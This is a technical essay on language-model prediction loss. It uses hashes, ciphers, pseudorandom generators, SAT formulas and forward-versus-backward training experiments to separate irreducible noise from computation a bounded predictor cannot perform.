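The entropy of the pair is 100 bits, so the other 256 bits in the last row are excess loss. Of these, 100 come from failing to find the plaintext, and 156 come from failing to recognise which hashes can occur, which is a separate problem and just as hard. The obvious way to solve either is to hash all the plaintexts, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion hashes per second.

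The total of 356 assumes that the predictor does no searching. A little searching helps, because the plaintext appears piece by piece. Once 80 of its 100 bits are on the page, about a million completions remain, and a predictor with time to hash them all would find the right one and save the last 20 bits. Saving each further bit requires trying twice as many hashes. A predictor can make some progress this way without any insight into the hash function, but the search soon becomes impossibly large.

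The example also depends on the plaintext being hard to guess. If the writer had chosen from a million phrases, a predictor could hash them all in advance and keep the results in a table. Many real passwords are weak in this way.

### Why order changes the work but not the entropy

The two optimal totals agree because of the chain rule of probability. Write x for the plaintext and y for the hash. The probability of the pair can be split in either order:

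p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Taking minus the logarithm turns the products into sums of losses, and averaging over all pairs gives

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y).

In the example, both splits are 100 + 0, so a loss-optimal predictor must have the same total loss whichever half comes first.

But the factors take very different amounts of work to evaluate. In the first order, p(x) is always 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and finding p(y | x) takes one run of the hash function. In the second order, the predictor needs the probability of a hash before it has seen any plaintext,

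p(y) = Σ p(x) · p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all 2¹⁰⁰ plaintexts. Every term is zero except possibly one, and finding out whether that one exists means searching for it. The other factor, p(x | y), needs the same search. So printing the hash first turns a single calculation into an enormous one. Entropy depends only on how probability is distributed over the pairs, which is the same in both cases.

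The chain rule also applies to a predictor's own probabilities, provided that they come from the same joint distribution in both orders. A predictor with limited time doesn't meet this condition. It gives the correct pair a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if it reads the plaintext first, but 2⁻³⁵⁶ if it reads the hash first.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* includes the effect of order among its paradoxes of information. In Shannon's theory, two items contain the same information in either order, yet cryptography relies on functions that are easy to predict in one direction and hard in the other. The paper notes that language models also learn English better forwards than backwards. It answers the paradox by limiting the observer's computing time, and under such a limit the chain rule no longer holds in general.

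### When the good predictor is fast but nobody can find it

For the hash, the loss-optimal predictor would need an enormous amount of computing on every document. Fortnow gives another example, in which a perfect predictor would need little computing. Suppose a collection of text contains many pairs, each an encrypted block followed by the original, with the same secret key used throughout. Suppose also that the originals are random and the cipher, such as AES, works on blocks of 128 bits. A predictor with the key stored in its parameters would have a loss of 128 bits on the encrypted block, then decrypt it and predict the original with no loss. A predictor without the key would have a loss of 128 bits on each block, or 256 in all.

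The 128 extra bits are again excess loss. The same 128-bit key is used throughout, so a handful of pairs is normally enough to rule out every other key. The training text therefore contains the information needed to identify the key, but extracting it would mean breaking the cipher. Fortnow concludes that an efficient learning process cannot in general find the best computable distribution, even when that distribution would fit in the model's weights. Unlike with the hash, reversing the order wouldn't help, because without the key the encrypted block is just as hard to predict from the original.

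The cipher shows that a model's size and speed are not always the obstacle. The model that gives the true probabilities could be small and fast, and training still wouldn't find it. An objector therefore can't always answer the reply by imagining much larger and faster models.

### Formulas followed by their solutions

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result about language models without using one-way functions. An autoregressive model predicts each symbol from the ones before it. The paper constructs a set of strings that are easy to score as wholes but whose next-symbol probabilities are intractable to compute.

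Each string consists of a logical formula followed by a solution to it. The formula combines variables that can be true or false, using "and", "or" and "not", and a solution is a list of 1s and 0s that makes the whole formula true. One of their examples, in ordinary notation, is

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄),

which the values 1101 satisfy. To score a string, a program checks whether the proposed solution works. If it does, the string gets a weight of (1/3)ᴸ⁺¹, where L is its length, and otherwise it gets zero. Dividing by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities. All solutions to the same formula have the same length, so they are all equally likely once the formula is on the page.

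This example has 11 solutions, 8 with A₁ true and 3 with A₁ false. So after reading the formula, a loss-optimal predictor must assign a probability of 8/11, about 73%, to the next symbol being 1. Four variables have only sixteen possibilities, which are easy to list and check, but 400 variables have 2⁴⁰⁰, and no known method counts the solutions efficiently for every formula.

The 8/11 matters because the preceding text doesn't determine this continuation. Eleven solutions are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits and no predictor can reliably predict which one will appear. But assigning the right probabilities still requires information about the whole set of solutions. The reply to the objection therefore also applies to text with no single right answer, because the probabilities of noise can be hard to calculate.

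To prove that no fast model handles all such formulas, Lin and colleagues showed that such a model could be used to decide whether any formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem. Their proof turns a formula F into a new formula with one extra variable, called the switch, placed first. The new formula is true if the switch is on and F is true, or if the switch and all the other variables are off. It always has at least one solution, with everything off, but it has a solution with the switch on only if F has a solution. The probability that a 1 follows the new formula is therefore above zero exactly when F has a solution, so a single prediction is enough to decide whether it does.

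The theorem lets the number of parameters in the model grow with the length of the text, as long as the growth is polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length. The parameters can come from any amount of training, or even from an oracle that supplies the best possible values. The model must compute each next-symbol probability in polynomial time. Under these conditions, no model gets the probabilities right for formulas of every length, assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P/poly is the class of problems that a fast program can solve with the help of a stored text of moderate size for each input length. Here the model's parameters serve as the stored text. The assumption is stronger than the better-known conjecture that P and NP differ, but most complexity theorists believe it.

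Settling for less than exact probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Lin and colleagues proved that for some distributions of this kind:

- no such model gives positive probability to exactly the right strings
- any such model that gives positive probability to all the right strings will rank some wrong string at least as high as some right one
- no such model can approximate the nonzero probabilities to within any constant factor, even if it may use random numbers and has to succeed only two times in three.

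There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. A model could store the answers for every prefix in a lookup table, but the table would grow exponentially with the length of the text. It could also take far longer to compute each symbol. The most interesting option is to let the model write hidden symbols before the visible ones. It can then choose a solution first and print a formula to match, much like a GAN that chooses a phrase before it prints the hash. This lets the model generate from a much wider range of distributions. But computing the probability of the visible text would then require adding up the contributions of all the hidden texts that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many.

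The theorem has an important weakness as evidence about log loss, because log loss is an average and the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that every fast model fails on some formulas, not that it fails on typical ones. A model that failed on only one formula in a trillion would be consistent with the theorem, but its excess loss might be too small to measure. Lin and colleagues said they didn't know whether the result extends to most sets of strings that are easy to check, and linked the question to unsolved problems about how hard NP-complete problems are on average. Fortnow's pairs avoid this weakness but require a stronger assumption. A one-way function is by definition hard to invert on randomly chosen inputs, so a fast predictor fails on nearly every pair, which raises its average loss.

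### Chess games and other text that gives the outcome first

Few people write out hashes or logical formulas. Two commenters under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued about something closer to ordinary text, the records of chess games. One of them, titotal, imagined an advanced GPT trained on every game between humans but on none played with a computer's help. titotal agreed that predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves at his peak would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but argued that the model would use that understanding to play human chess, and that Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would crush it.

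Tom Shlomi replied that titotal's argument works for game records that list only the moves, because they follow the order in which things happened. But many records name the winner before the first move. Shlomi claimed that a good enough predictor trained on such records would play at a superhuman level if someone named the winner at the start of the record.

We can work out what the announcement changes. Suppose that in some position human players choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and that White goes on to win 50% of the games after A and 80% of the games after B. Among games that White wins, the share with move B is

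(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.53 ≈ 15%.

A loss-optimal predictor must raise the probability of B from 10% to 15% once "White wins" is in its context. To do so, it has to compute how much B improves White's chances, which the players may have misjudged. Putting the result first therefore rewards judging positions better than the players did.

It's less clear that the predictor would then play superhuman chess. It still chooses the ordinary move A 85% of the time, and it almost never plays a move that humans almost never play. Repeating the small shift on every move should make it somewhat stronger than the people in the records, but Shlomi gave no argument that this would be enough to beat everyone. The 80% success rate is also against human opponents, and a move that works by setting a trap would do worse against Stockfish.

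Chess problems are a better example for Shlomi's side. A book prints a position with the words "White to play and mate in four" and gives the solution below. The composer could work backwards from the final mate. In a sound problem only one first move works, so the position determines how the solution begins, and a loss-optimal predictor has to find that move however well the composer has hidden it.

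Shlomi's more extreme example, texts that list the outputs of circuits before the inputs, is close to what Lin and colleagues studied. A logical formula is a kind of circuit, and a solution is an input that makes the circuit output "true". A predictor that was perfect on all such texts would be the NP-oracle that Shlomi described, but one with a very low average loss might not be, because most of the circuits in real texts could be easy.

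titotal answered that the loss function does limit a model once efficiency matters. Stockfish and AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, already far exceeded the best human players, while the GPT of April 2023 still made illegal moves with what titotal took to be the same amount of computation. titotal couldn't rule out that a later GPT would beat the best humans, but maintained that it would do so by matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish doesn't have. This is a reasonable point about the best way to build a chess player. It doesn't contradict Shlomi, who was talking about what the lowest possible loss requires, however inefficient it may be to get there.

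Plenty of other writing puts the result before the work that led to it. Mathematicians state a theorem before its proof, puzzle books print the puzzle before the solution, and scientists summarise their findings in an abstract before reporting the measurements. But this order alone doesn't make prediction hard. A news story may open with a warehouse fire and explain three paragraphs later that faulty wiring caused it. Given only the opening, the cause could equally have been a cigarette or an arsonist, so a predictor may be able to do little more than estimate how often each cause occurs. The hash-like difficulty arises only when the outcome contains enough information to narrow down its causes and working back to them takes far more computing than working forwards did. A theorem and its proof often meet both requirements, although a theorem may have several proofs and each can be worded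 in many ways.

### What this proves about the optimum

If one-way functions exist, no fast predictor can do the computations needed to reach zero excess loss on some kinds of text. One such kind is enough to refute step 4 of the objection, the claim that the best possible loss doesn't require inverting the process that made the text. The conclusion doesn't depend on today's hash functions. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed that anyone who imagines a model strong enough to break SHA-256 has conceded that it would be superhuman, and that the model would still fail on longer or different hashes.

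This claim is about perfect performance, and it may have little bearing on a trained model. Paul Christiano illustrated the difference with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. In one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because perfect play requires breaking the encryption. But a system trained on it would win a third of its games by choosing at random, and Christiano thought it uninteresting to call its task extremely hard. A predictor of the opponent's move has a log loss of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per round if it can't break the cipher, and zero if it can. So the amount of loss that could be removed doesn't indicate how much computing that would take.

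Jan Kulveit made a related criticism of the comparison between predicting text and being human. In his view, a task has a definite difficulty only once someone specifies how well it must be done. Perfectly predicting the signals that reach a human retina is as hard as perfectly predicting internet text, but people get by with much less accurate predictions. On this view, the reply shows that predicting text is hard at the strictest possible standard. Much of the improvement between current models and that standard might come from skills unrelated to one-way functions.

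The reply also gives no reason to think that such text is common. Suppose a hash and its plaintext take up about 114 characters, 64 for the hash and 50 for the plaintext. If one such pair occurred in every 100 million bytes of training text, the 256 bits of excess loss would raise a model's average by 0.0000026 bits per byte, which is too little to notice. If such pairs made up a tenth of all text, the excess loss would raise the average by about 0.22 bits per byte.

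## Predictors with limited computing time: hard computations that look like noise

An objector can grant that the optimum requires breaking hash functions and restate the objection for models that people can build. No such model will break SHA-256, so the best it can do on each bit of a hash is to output 50%, as it would for a coin flip. A computation far beyond the model's reach therefore has the same effect on its loss as noise. On this view, a real model gets the lowest loss it can by assigning sensible odds to whatever it can't work out, without doing anything infeasible.

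The idea is much older than language models. Fortnow's paper opens with a 1773 passage in which Pierre-Simon Laplace attributes the science of probability to the weakness of the human mind. He thought people use probabilities when the causes of an event are too many or too complicated for them to follow. Cryptographers have since made a version of this idea precise.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. To define "tell from", take any fast program A that reads a string and answers 0 or 1, and call it a test. Run it on the generator's outputs G(s) for random seeds s, then on truly random strings r of the same length, and compare how often it answers 1:

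advantage of A = |Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(r) = 1]|.

G is a pseudorandom generator if this advantage is negligible for every fast test, including tests that use their own random numbers or a stored text of moderate size.

Anything a fast program can measure counts as a test. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of quicksort, a standard sorting method that makes random choices as it runs. If quicksort took noticeably longer with a generator's output than with true random bits, the generator would fail a test based on running time. A pseudorandom generator passes every such test, so quicksort must run about as fast with its output as with true random bits.

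One way to build a generator is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and join the results. JAX, a machine-learning library, produces its random numbers this way, with the key as the seed. Nobody has proved that any generator meets the definition, but Fortnow cites a 1999 proof by Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby that one that does can be built from any one-way function. The restated objection therefore needs no stronger assumption than the reply it responds to.

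John von Neumann joked in 1951 that anyone who considers producing random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". He was right in terms of entropy, because a fixed algorithm can't add randomness to its seed. But a program with limited computing time can't distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from truly random digits.

### Yao's next-bit result

A test examines a finished string, whereas a language model predicts each piece from the pieces before it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* credits Andrew Yao with showing, in 1982, that a generator passes every fast test exactly when no fast program, given all the earlier bits of an output, can guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time.

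Half of the equivalence is easy to show. Suppose a program, given the first 499 bits of the generator's output, could guess the 500th correctly 60% of the time. We could turn it into a test that answers 1 whenever the guess matches the 500th bit. The test would answer 1 for 60% of the generator's outputs but only 50% of random strings, so the generator would fail.

A standard proof of the converse uses hybrid strings, in which the first i bits come from a generator and the rest are coin flips. Suppose all strings are a million bits long, and a test outputs 1 for 60% of the generator's strings and 50% of random strings. As i goes from 0 to a million, the hybrid changes from entirely random to entirely generated, so the test's rate of outputting 1 goes from 50% to 60%. At least one step must therefore raise the rate by at least 0.1/1,000,000. Say this happens when the 500th bit changes from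 a coin flip to a generated bit.

To guess the 500th bit of a real output, a predictor can take the first 499 bits, add a random guess for the 500th, fill in the rest with coin flips, and run the test. If the test outputs 1, the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it switches to the opposite bit. The test outputs 1 slightly more often when the 500th bit is the generated one, so the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, 50.00001% in this example. That edge still counts as noticeable in the theory, because it shrinks only in proportion to the length of the string.

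A small edge in guessing reduces log loss very little. A predictor that guesses each bit correctly 51% of the time, and assigns each guess a probability of 51%, reduces log loss by less than 0.0003 bits per bit compared with one that always assigns 50%.

### A 128-bit seed and a million bits

Suppose a document consists of a million bits that somebody made by picking a random 128-bit key for the AES cipher and encrypting the numbers from 1 to 7,813. The key fixes the whole document, so its entropy is 128 bits. (Two keys could give the same document, but for strings this long the chance is far too small to matter.)

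A loss-optimal predictor that knows the method could keep a list of all 2¹²⁸ possible documents and cross out those that don't match the bits seen so far. It treats roughly the first 128 bits as coin flips. Soon after that it has only one document left, so it predicts the remaining bits with certainty, for a total loss of 128 bits.

A bounded predictor outputs 50% throughout and loses 1,000,000 bits, of which 999,872 are excess loss. To generate the full list, it would have to try every key, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. Partial searching saved a few bits on the hash and its plaintext because the plaintext appeared piece by piece, but here the key never appears in the text. A predictor that tries 2⁶⁰ keys (more than a billion billion) has a 2⁻⁶⁸ chance of finding the right one, so the search saves about 0.000000000000003 bits on average.

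If the document began with the key, any predictor that could run AES would lose only 128 bits in all.

### Fortnow's theorem

Trying keys and outputting 50% might not be the only options. A cleverer model could perhaps find some statistical regularity in the generator's output and gain a little on every bit. Fortnow proved in April 2026 that it can't gain anything worth having. His theorem compares three distributions over strings of n bits: D, the output of a pseudorandom generator on random seeds; U, the uniform distribution, which makes every string equally likely; and μ, the distribution that a machine learning model assigns. He makes two assumptions about μ:

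- A program of polynomial size can compute the model's next-bit probabilities. The program may rely on a stored text of polynomial length, which represents the model's parameters.
- The model has polynomially bounded max-entropy, meaning that for some fixed k it gives every string a probability of at least 2 to the power −nᵏ.

Both are reasonable for language models. Fortnow estimates that the largest have about a trillion parameters and a context of about a million tokens, so the parameter count is roughly the square of the input length. A model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero, and the bound follows if the scores stay within reasonable limits.

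Assuming polynomial computing time is generous to the model, because a network of about a hundred layers can do only a limited number of steps in a row. Fortnow answers that a model can write out its reasoning or run code, but a model in ordinary pretraining can do neither before it predicts a token. However, the theorem is about what models can't do, so if it holds for models with this extra power, it also holds for models without it.

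U satisfies both conditions, since any model can output 50% every time. So the permitted model that best fits D must fit it at least as well as U does, which in symbols is

KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U).

The right-hand side is n minus the length of the seed, or 999,872 bits in the AES example. By the theorem, KL(U‖μ) is negligible for every permitted μ that satisfies this inequality. The permitted model that best fits the generator's output is therefore almost identical to a model of fair coin flips.

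The proof uses the model's own loss as a test. Let

f(x) = log 1/μ(x) − n,

which is the model's loss on the string x minus the n bits that a 50% predictor would lose.

1. Averaged over the generator's outputs, f equals KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is zero or less by assumption.
2. Averaged over truly random strings, f equals KL(U‖μ), which is zero or more, like every KL divergence.
3. These averages can differ only negligibly. If they differed noticeably, a fast program could compute the model's loss on a string, divide it by nᵏ, and answer 1 with that probability. It would answer 1 noticeably more often for one kind of string than for the other, and G would not be a pseudorandom generator.
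4. The average over random strings is therefore at most negligibly above zero, so μ is nearly uniform.

The bound on max-entropy keeps the number in step 3 between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Without the bound, a model could make KL(U‖μ) enormous by putting almost no probability on a single string. Fortnow shows that even then, the total variation distance between μ and U is negligible.

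The same steps limit what a model can gain. The average over the generator's outputs can be only negligibly below zero, so no permitted model beats the 50% predictor by more than a negligible fraction of a bit over the whole string. An unbounded predictor would beat it by 999,872 bits. This case is worse than that of a cipher with one key used throughout a corpus. There, a small, fast, nearly perfect predictor exists but training can't find it, whereas no such predictor exists when every document has its own seed.

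The theorem is asymptotic, so it covers generators whose seeds grow with their outputs. AES has a fixed 128-bit key, so we have to assume separately that nobody can break it with the computers available. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the uniform distribution. A model that picks up accidental patterns in a small training set will do worse than 50%.

Fortnow also argues more broadly that the world produces data through long chains of complicated interactions, and that a model restricted to fast computation has to represent much of this complexity as chance. He thinks this is a large part of why machine learning works so well, because a model can assign odds where it would otherwise have to commit to an answer. That is plausible, but it goes well beyond the theorem, which concerns data that cryptographers designed to have no detectable pattern. Weather is also too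 complicated to calculate far ahead, but forecasters predict it better with faster computers.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Conditional entropy can't express any of this because it doesn't account for computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes two quantities that do. Both build on minimum description length, an established principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained.

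Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on computing steps. Consider all programs P that, within that limit, can both produce samples and calculate the probability of any given dataset. Write |P| for the length of the program in bits, and let Q be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over X. Then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |Q|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log 1/Q(X)].

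Time-bounded entropy is the chosen program's remaining loss on the data. It is meant to measure everything unpredictable at the given budget, whether because it is truly random or because computing it would take too long. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the program. It is meant to measure the structure that a predictor with this budget can learn from the data.

For a million coin flips, the best program is a few lines that output 50%. The epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. The paper proves that for any polynomial time limit, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the same values. If k is the length of the seed, n the length of the output and ε the largest advantage of any fast test, then

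n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The ordinary entropy is only k. Even the shortest fast program that prints a particular output has a length of only about k, since it can contain the seed and run the generator. So a short description exists, but nobody who has only the output can find it.

H_T can be higher than the lowest loss that any program can reach in time T, because a longer program is chosen only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds in length. If a 10,000-bit routine for factoring would save 5,000 bits on a dataset, the best program leaves it out, and those 5,000 bits count as unpredictable. On a dataset with ten times as many factored numbers, the same routine would save about 50,000 bits, so the best program would include it. Time-bounded entropy per token therefore tends to fall as datasets grow, even if no individual program gets better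 at predicting.

Experiments with cellular automata show how the two quantities can differ. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers gave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row completely determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero under every rule.

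| Rule | What the automaton produces | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent disorder | Hardly moved | High | Low |
| 54 | A mixture of order and disorder | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

As the restated objection predicts, the networks treated rule 30's continuation as noise even though it was fully determined. Rule 54 fits the objection less well. The networks could not fully predict it either, but they kept finding more structure as they trained.

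### The encrypted game and cognitive economy

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had informally reached the same position in 2023. Paul Christiano wrote that GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit of its task and could keep improving more or less indefinitely, so it meant little to talk about how difficult the task was. When asked why, he gave the example of playing rock paper scissors when the opponent's move is visible but encrypted with RSA.

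In a second version of that game, the message could be a string of coin flips unrelated to the move. Against an opponent who plays at random, every feasible player wins a third of the rounds in both versions. Perfect play wins every round of Christiano's game but only a third of the rounds in the other. So we can't tell from a 33% win rate how hard perfect play is, or whether any improvement is possible.

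In this example, the players must add random padding to each move before encrypting it, as practical systems do, to keep opponents from doing better than chance. RSA is a public-key cipher, so anyone can encrypt messages with it. Without the padding, a short program could win every round by encrypting "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and checking which result matched the opponent's message.

Christiano preferred to compare the difficulty of tasks at levels of performance that have already been reached. He thought matching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task. He accepted Yudkowsky's main point, agreeing that reaching perfect loss would be much harder than being human and that training towards it could produce wildly superhuman systems.

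Jan Kulveit's criticism centred on limited resources. In his view, neither humans nor GPTs are trying to predict with unlimited computation, and both face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error the most. A smart but bounded mind probably wouldn't devote much capacity to modelling a string introduced as a list of random numbers, especially if working out where the numbers came from looked likely to take a lot of computation. He thought that giving "mongo" a 20% probability would require so much data and such abundant computation that it was a matter for philosophical thought experiments, far beyond superintelligence.

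Kulveit applied the same reasoning to people, whose brains also try to predict what reaches the senses. He mentioned a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that announced the Higgs particle. The work required a model that could predict the combined results of a vast number of collisions, but the physicists did not need to predict each one.

Suppose a model has room for one more skill, and that learning to factor medium-sized numbers would save 11 bits on each of 1,000 lines in the training text, or 11,000 bits. A slightly better sense of where commas go would save 0.01 bits at each of a billion places, or 10 million bits, so training will favour the commas. But a larger model has room for more skills, and at some size factoring may become the most useful one left to learn. Kulveit's argument therefore explains the order in which a predictor is likely to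 acquire abilities better than it explains when the predictor will stop acquiring them.

### Between trivial and cryptographic

Cryptographers design pseudorandom generators and ciphers so that no feasible increase in computing helps predict their output. But a machine can easily do many other computations that a person can't do at reading speed.

A list might give 3,976,331,189 as the product of two five-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person who tries the primes in order will find a factor at 48,611, the 5,000th prime. At one division a minute this takes 83 hours, while a laptop does it in under a millisecond. A predictor that can't factor the product can still use its size to narrow the first prime listed down to about 5,400 candidates, for a loss of about 12 bits. A predictor that can factor it loses only 1 bit, for the order in which the primes are listed. The other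 11 bits are excess loss that a better predictor could feasibly remove, using an ability that no human reader has.

A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published his post, used this argument to defend it against Kulveit. The reviewer's point about the slope of the loss at human level requires only some tasks of this kind. Kulveit replied in the thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had never disputed this. He objected to one step in the reasoning, which he read as a mathematical comparison between the task of predicting text and the task of being human.

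Another participant replied that the same is true of nearly every task, such as computing digits of pi or playing chess, and that many people still get it wrong. A short comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, confirmed that this was the intended reading. Digits of pi are a good example of the middle range. They look patternless, but a predictor that calculates them can avoid the 3.32 bits it would otherwise lose on each digit.

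Ordinary prose contains milder cases. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* quotes Ilya Sutskever's argument that a model that can predict the criminal's name when a murder mystery reveals it must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, leaving the reader to work backwards. Many readers don't solve the mystery as they read, and a predictor that could reason more per page would have a lower loss on the name.

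The paper also includes an experiment with adjustable difficulty. The researchers took a random row of 32 cells, ran rule 30 for 4 steps, and asked a model to predict the result from the starting row with its first h cells removed. The hidden cells could have 2ʰ different values, so the best possible loss is h bits or very close to it. To reach it, a predictor has to work out which hidden values remain possible as the result appears. The models reached a loss of about h, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with h. The researchers thought this was consistent with trying every possible value and discarding those that didn't fit. The program that made the data did no such search, because it had the whole row from the beginning. The models therefore learned to do something that this program never did, and with more computing they could do it for a larger h.

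A language model may be unable to do a computation that is easy for a laptop. In the 64-cell experiment, an ordinary program can run rule 30 for 48 steps with 3,072 cell updates, but the networks, which had to produce the final row directly through a limited number of layers, made almost no progress. In a related experiment with rule 54, a model wrote out the intermediate rows first. With a small computing budget, this did worse than direct prediction, but above a certain budget it suddenly did better, probably because the model had learned to apply the rule step by step.

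So what counts as noise depends on both how much computing time a predictor has and how it can spend that time. Cryptographers have also studied much smaller gaps than the one between feasible and infeasible computation. Some constructions use functions meant to be hard only for programs limited to quadratic time, or for circuits of limited depth. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests that such gaps may matter for language models, because a transformer's depth is fixed unless it can write intermediate steps. Text could therefore contain a good deal that looks random to one generation of models but predictable to the next.

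### Two senses of "irreducible"

People who call part of a model's loss irreducible may mean that no predictor with the same information could remove it, however long it computed. That part is the conditional entropy. They may also mean that no predictor with a given computing budget could remove it. That part includes the conditional entropy and every computation that the budget doesn't cover. The examples so far give very different numbers for the two:

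| Text to predict | Lowest average loss for any predictor | For a person at reading speed | For a laptop with one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tosses of a fair coin | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| The first prime after a ten-digit product | 1 bit | About 12 bits | 1 bit |
| A million bits from a secret 128-bit seed | 128 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

The original objection relied on the first sense of the word, and it failed because hashes and factored numbers have almost no conditional entropy. The restated objection relies on the second sense and is right about hashes, which no feasible predictor can invert. But in this sense, the loss that remains for one predictor may not be a permanent limit, because a faster predictor might lower it. For example, a laptop can eliminate the 12 bits of loss on the ten-digit product that a reader can't.

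The two kinds are also easy to confuse. By definition, no fast test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin flips, so without information about how the document was made, no feasible analysis of the million bits would reveal that 999,872 of them were redundant.

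## How much of the remaining loss is computation rather than noise

Researchers therefore can't find the computable part of a model's loss just by inspecting the tokens it predicted badly. But they can change the predictor, keep the text and training data the same, and compare the average losses. If the new predictor's loss is lower, the old one's excess loss was at least the difference. Two such changes are reversing the order in which the model reads and letting it reason before each prediction.

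### The same text in both directions

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. Claude Shannon had tried a version of this on people in 1951. He noted that the entropy is equal in both directions. His subjects found guessing letters backwards much harder, but they scored only slightly worse.

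The researchers cut text from CC-100, a collection of web pages in many languages, into passages of 256 tokens. Both models in a pair had the same architecture and training settings and were trained on the same passages in the same order, but the backward model received the tokens of each passage in reverse.

By the chain rule, perfect predictors would have the same total loss whether they predicted text forwards or backwards, but the trained models did not. With 405 million parameters, the English models had a loss of 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, and the French models had 2.788 and 2.862. Forward models also did better in all nine other languages tested, which included Turkish, Vietnamese and Arabic. These differences are small, but chance doesn't explain them. Four runs of the Greek pair from different random starting points gave a gap of 0.069 nats, while each model's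 loss varied by only about 0.005.

### What the gap proves

Write H for the entropy per token, which both directions share, L→ and L← for the two losses, and E→ and E← for the two excess losses. Then

L← − L→ = (H + E←) − (H + E→) = E← − E→ ≤ E←,

because E→ can't be negative. The English backward model therefore had an excess loss of at least 0.022 nats per token, and the French one at least 0.074. H cancels, so the gap reveals nothing about how noisy the text is. It also sets no minimum for the excess loss of the forward model, which is the kind that people actually use.

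Any excess loss common to both directions also cancels, so the gap can be small even when the excess is large. For the smallest English models, with 4.9 million parameters, the backward model's loss was only 0.015 nats lower than the forward model's. But the forward model's loss was 4.599 nats, compared with 2.880 for the 405-million-parameter model, so at least 1.7 nats of it was excess.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained a pair of models on text whose entropy they could calculate. Each line contained two primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product. There are 9,592 such primes, so each line has an entropy of 17.6 nats in either direction.

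| Predictor | Loss on smaller prime | Loss on larger prime | Loss on product | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Trained, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 | 4.6 |
| Perfect, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Trained, backwards | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 | 12.4 |

The gap of 7.8 nats understates the backward model's true excess of 12.4 nats, because the forward model also had excess loss from imperfect multiplication. Seeing the product lowered the backward model's loss on the larger prime by only 0.57 nats, which is less than one bit. A laptop can easily multiply and factor numbers of this size, so more computation of the right kind could have removed nearly all the excess in both directions.

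### Larger models and stricter comparisons

*Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on English text with models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens.

| Model and text | Forward loss (nats per token) | Backward loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, general web pages | 2.668 | 2.724 | 0.056 |
| 2 billion parameters, educational web pages | 2.345 | 2.396 | 0.051 |
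| 8 billion parameters, educational web pages | 2.087 | 2.138 | 0.051 |

On the educational pages, the gap between the forward and backward models was the same at both sizes. But the larger forward model's loss was 0.258 nats lower than that of the 2-billion-parameter forward model. Comparing model sizes therefore shows at least five times as much excess loss in the smaller forward model as comparing reading orders shows in its backward counterpart.

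Some comparisons of this kind have had technical faults. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, found higher backward losses on neuroscience papers, but they had reversed the text letter by letter and trained a separate tokenizer on it, so the two models processed different tokens. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, corrected this and put a start marker before every passage. Without the marker, neither model has to predict the first token it reads, so the two totals leave out different tokens. They trained 27 GPT-2 models, and the forward ones still did better at all three sizes, by a margin that grew with model size.

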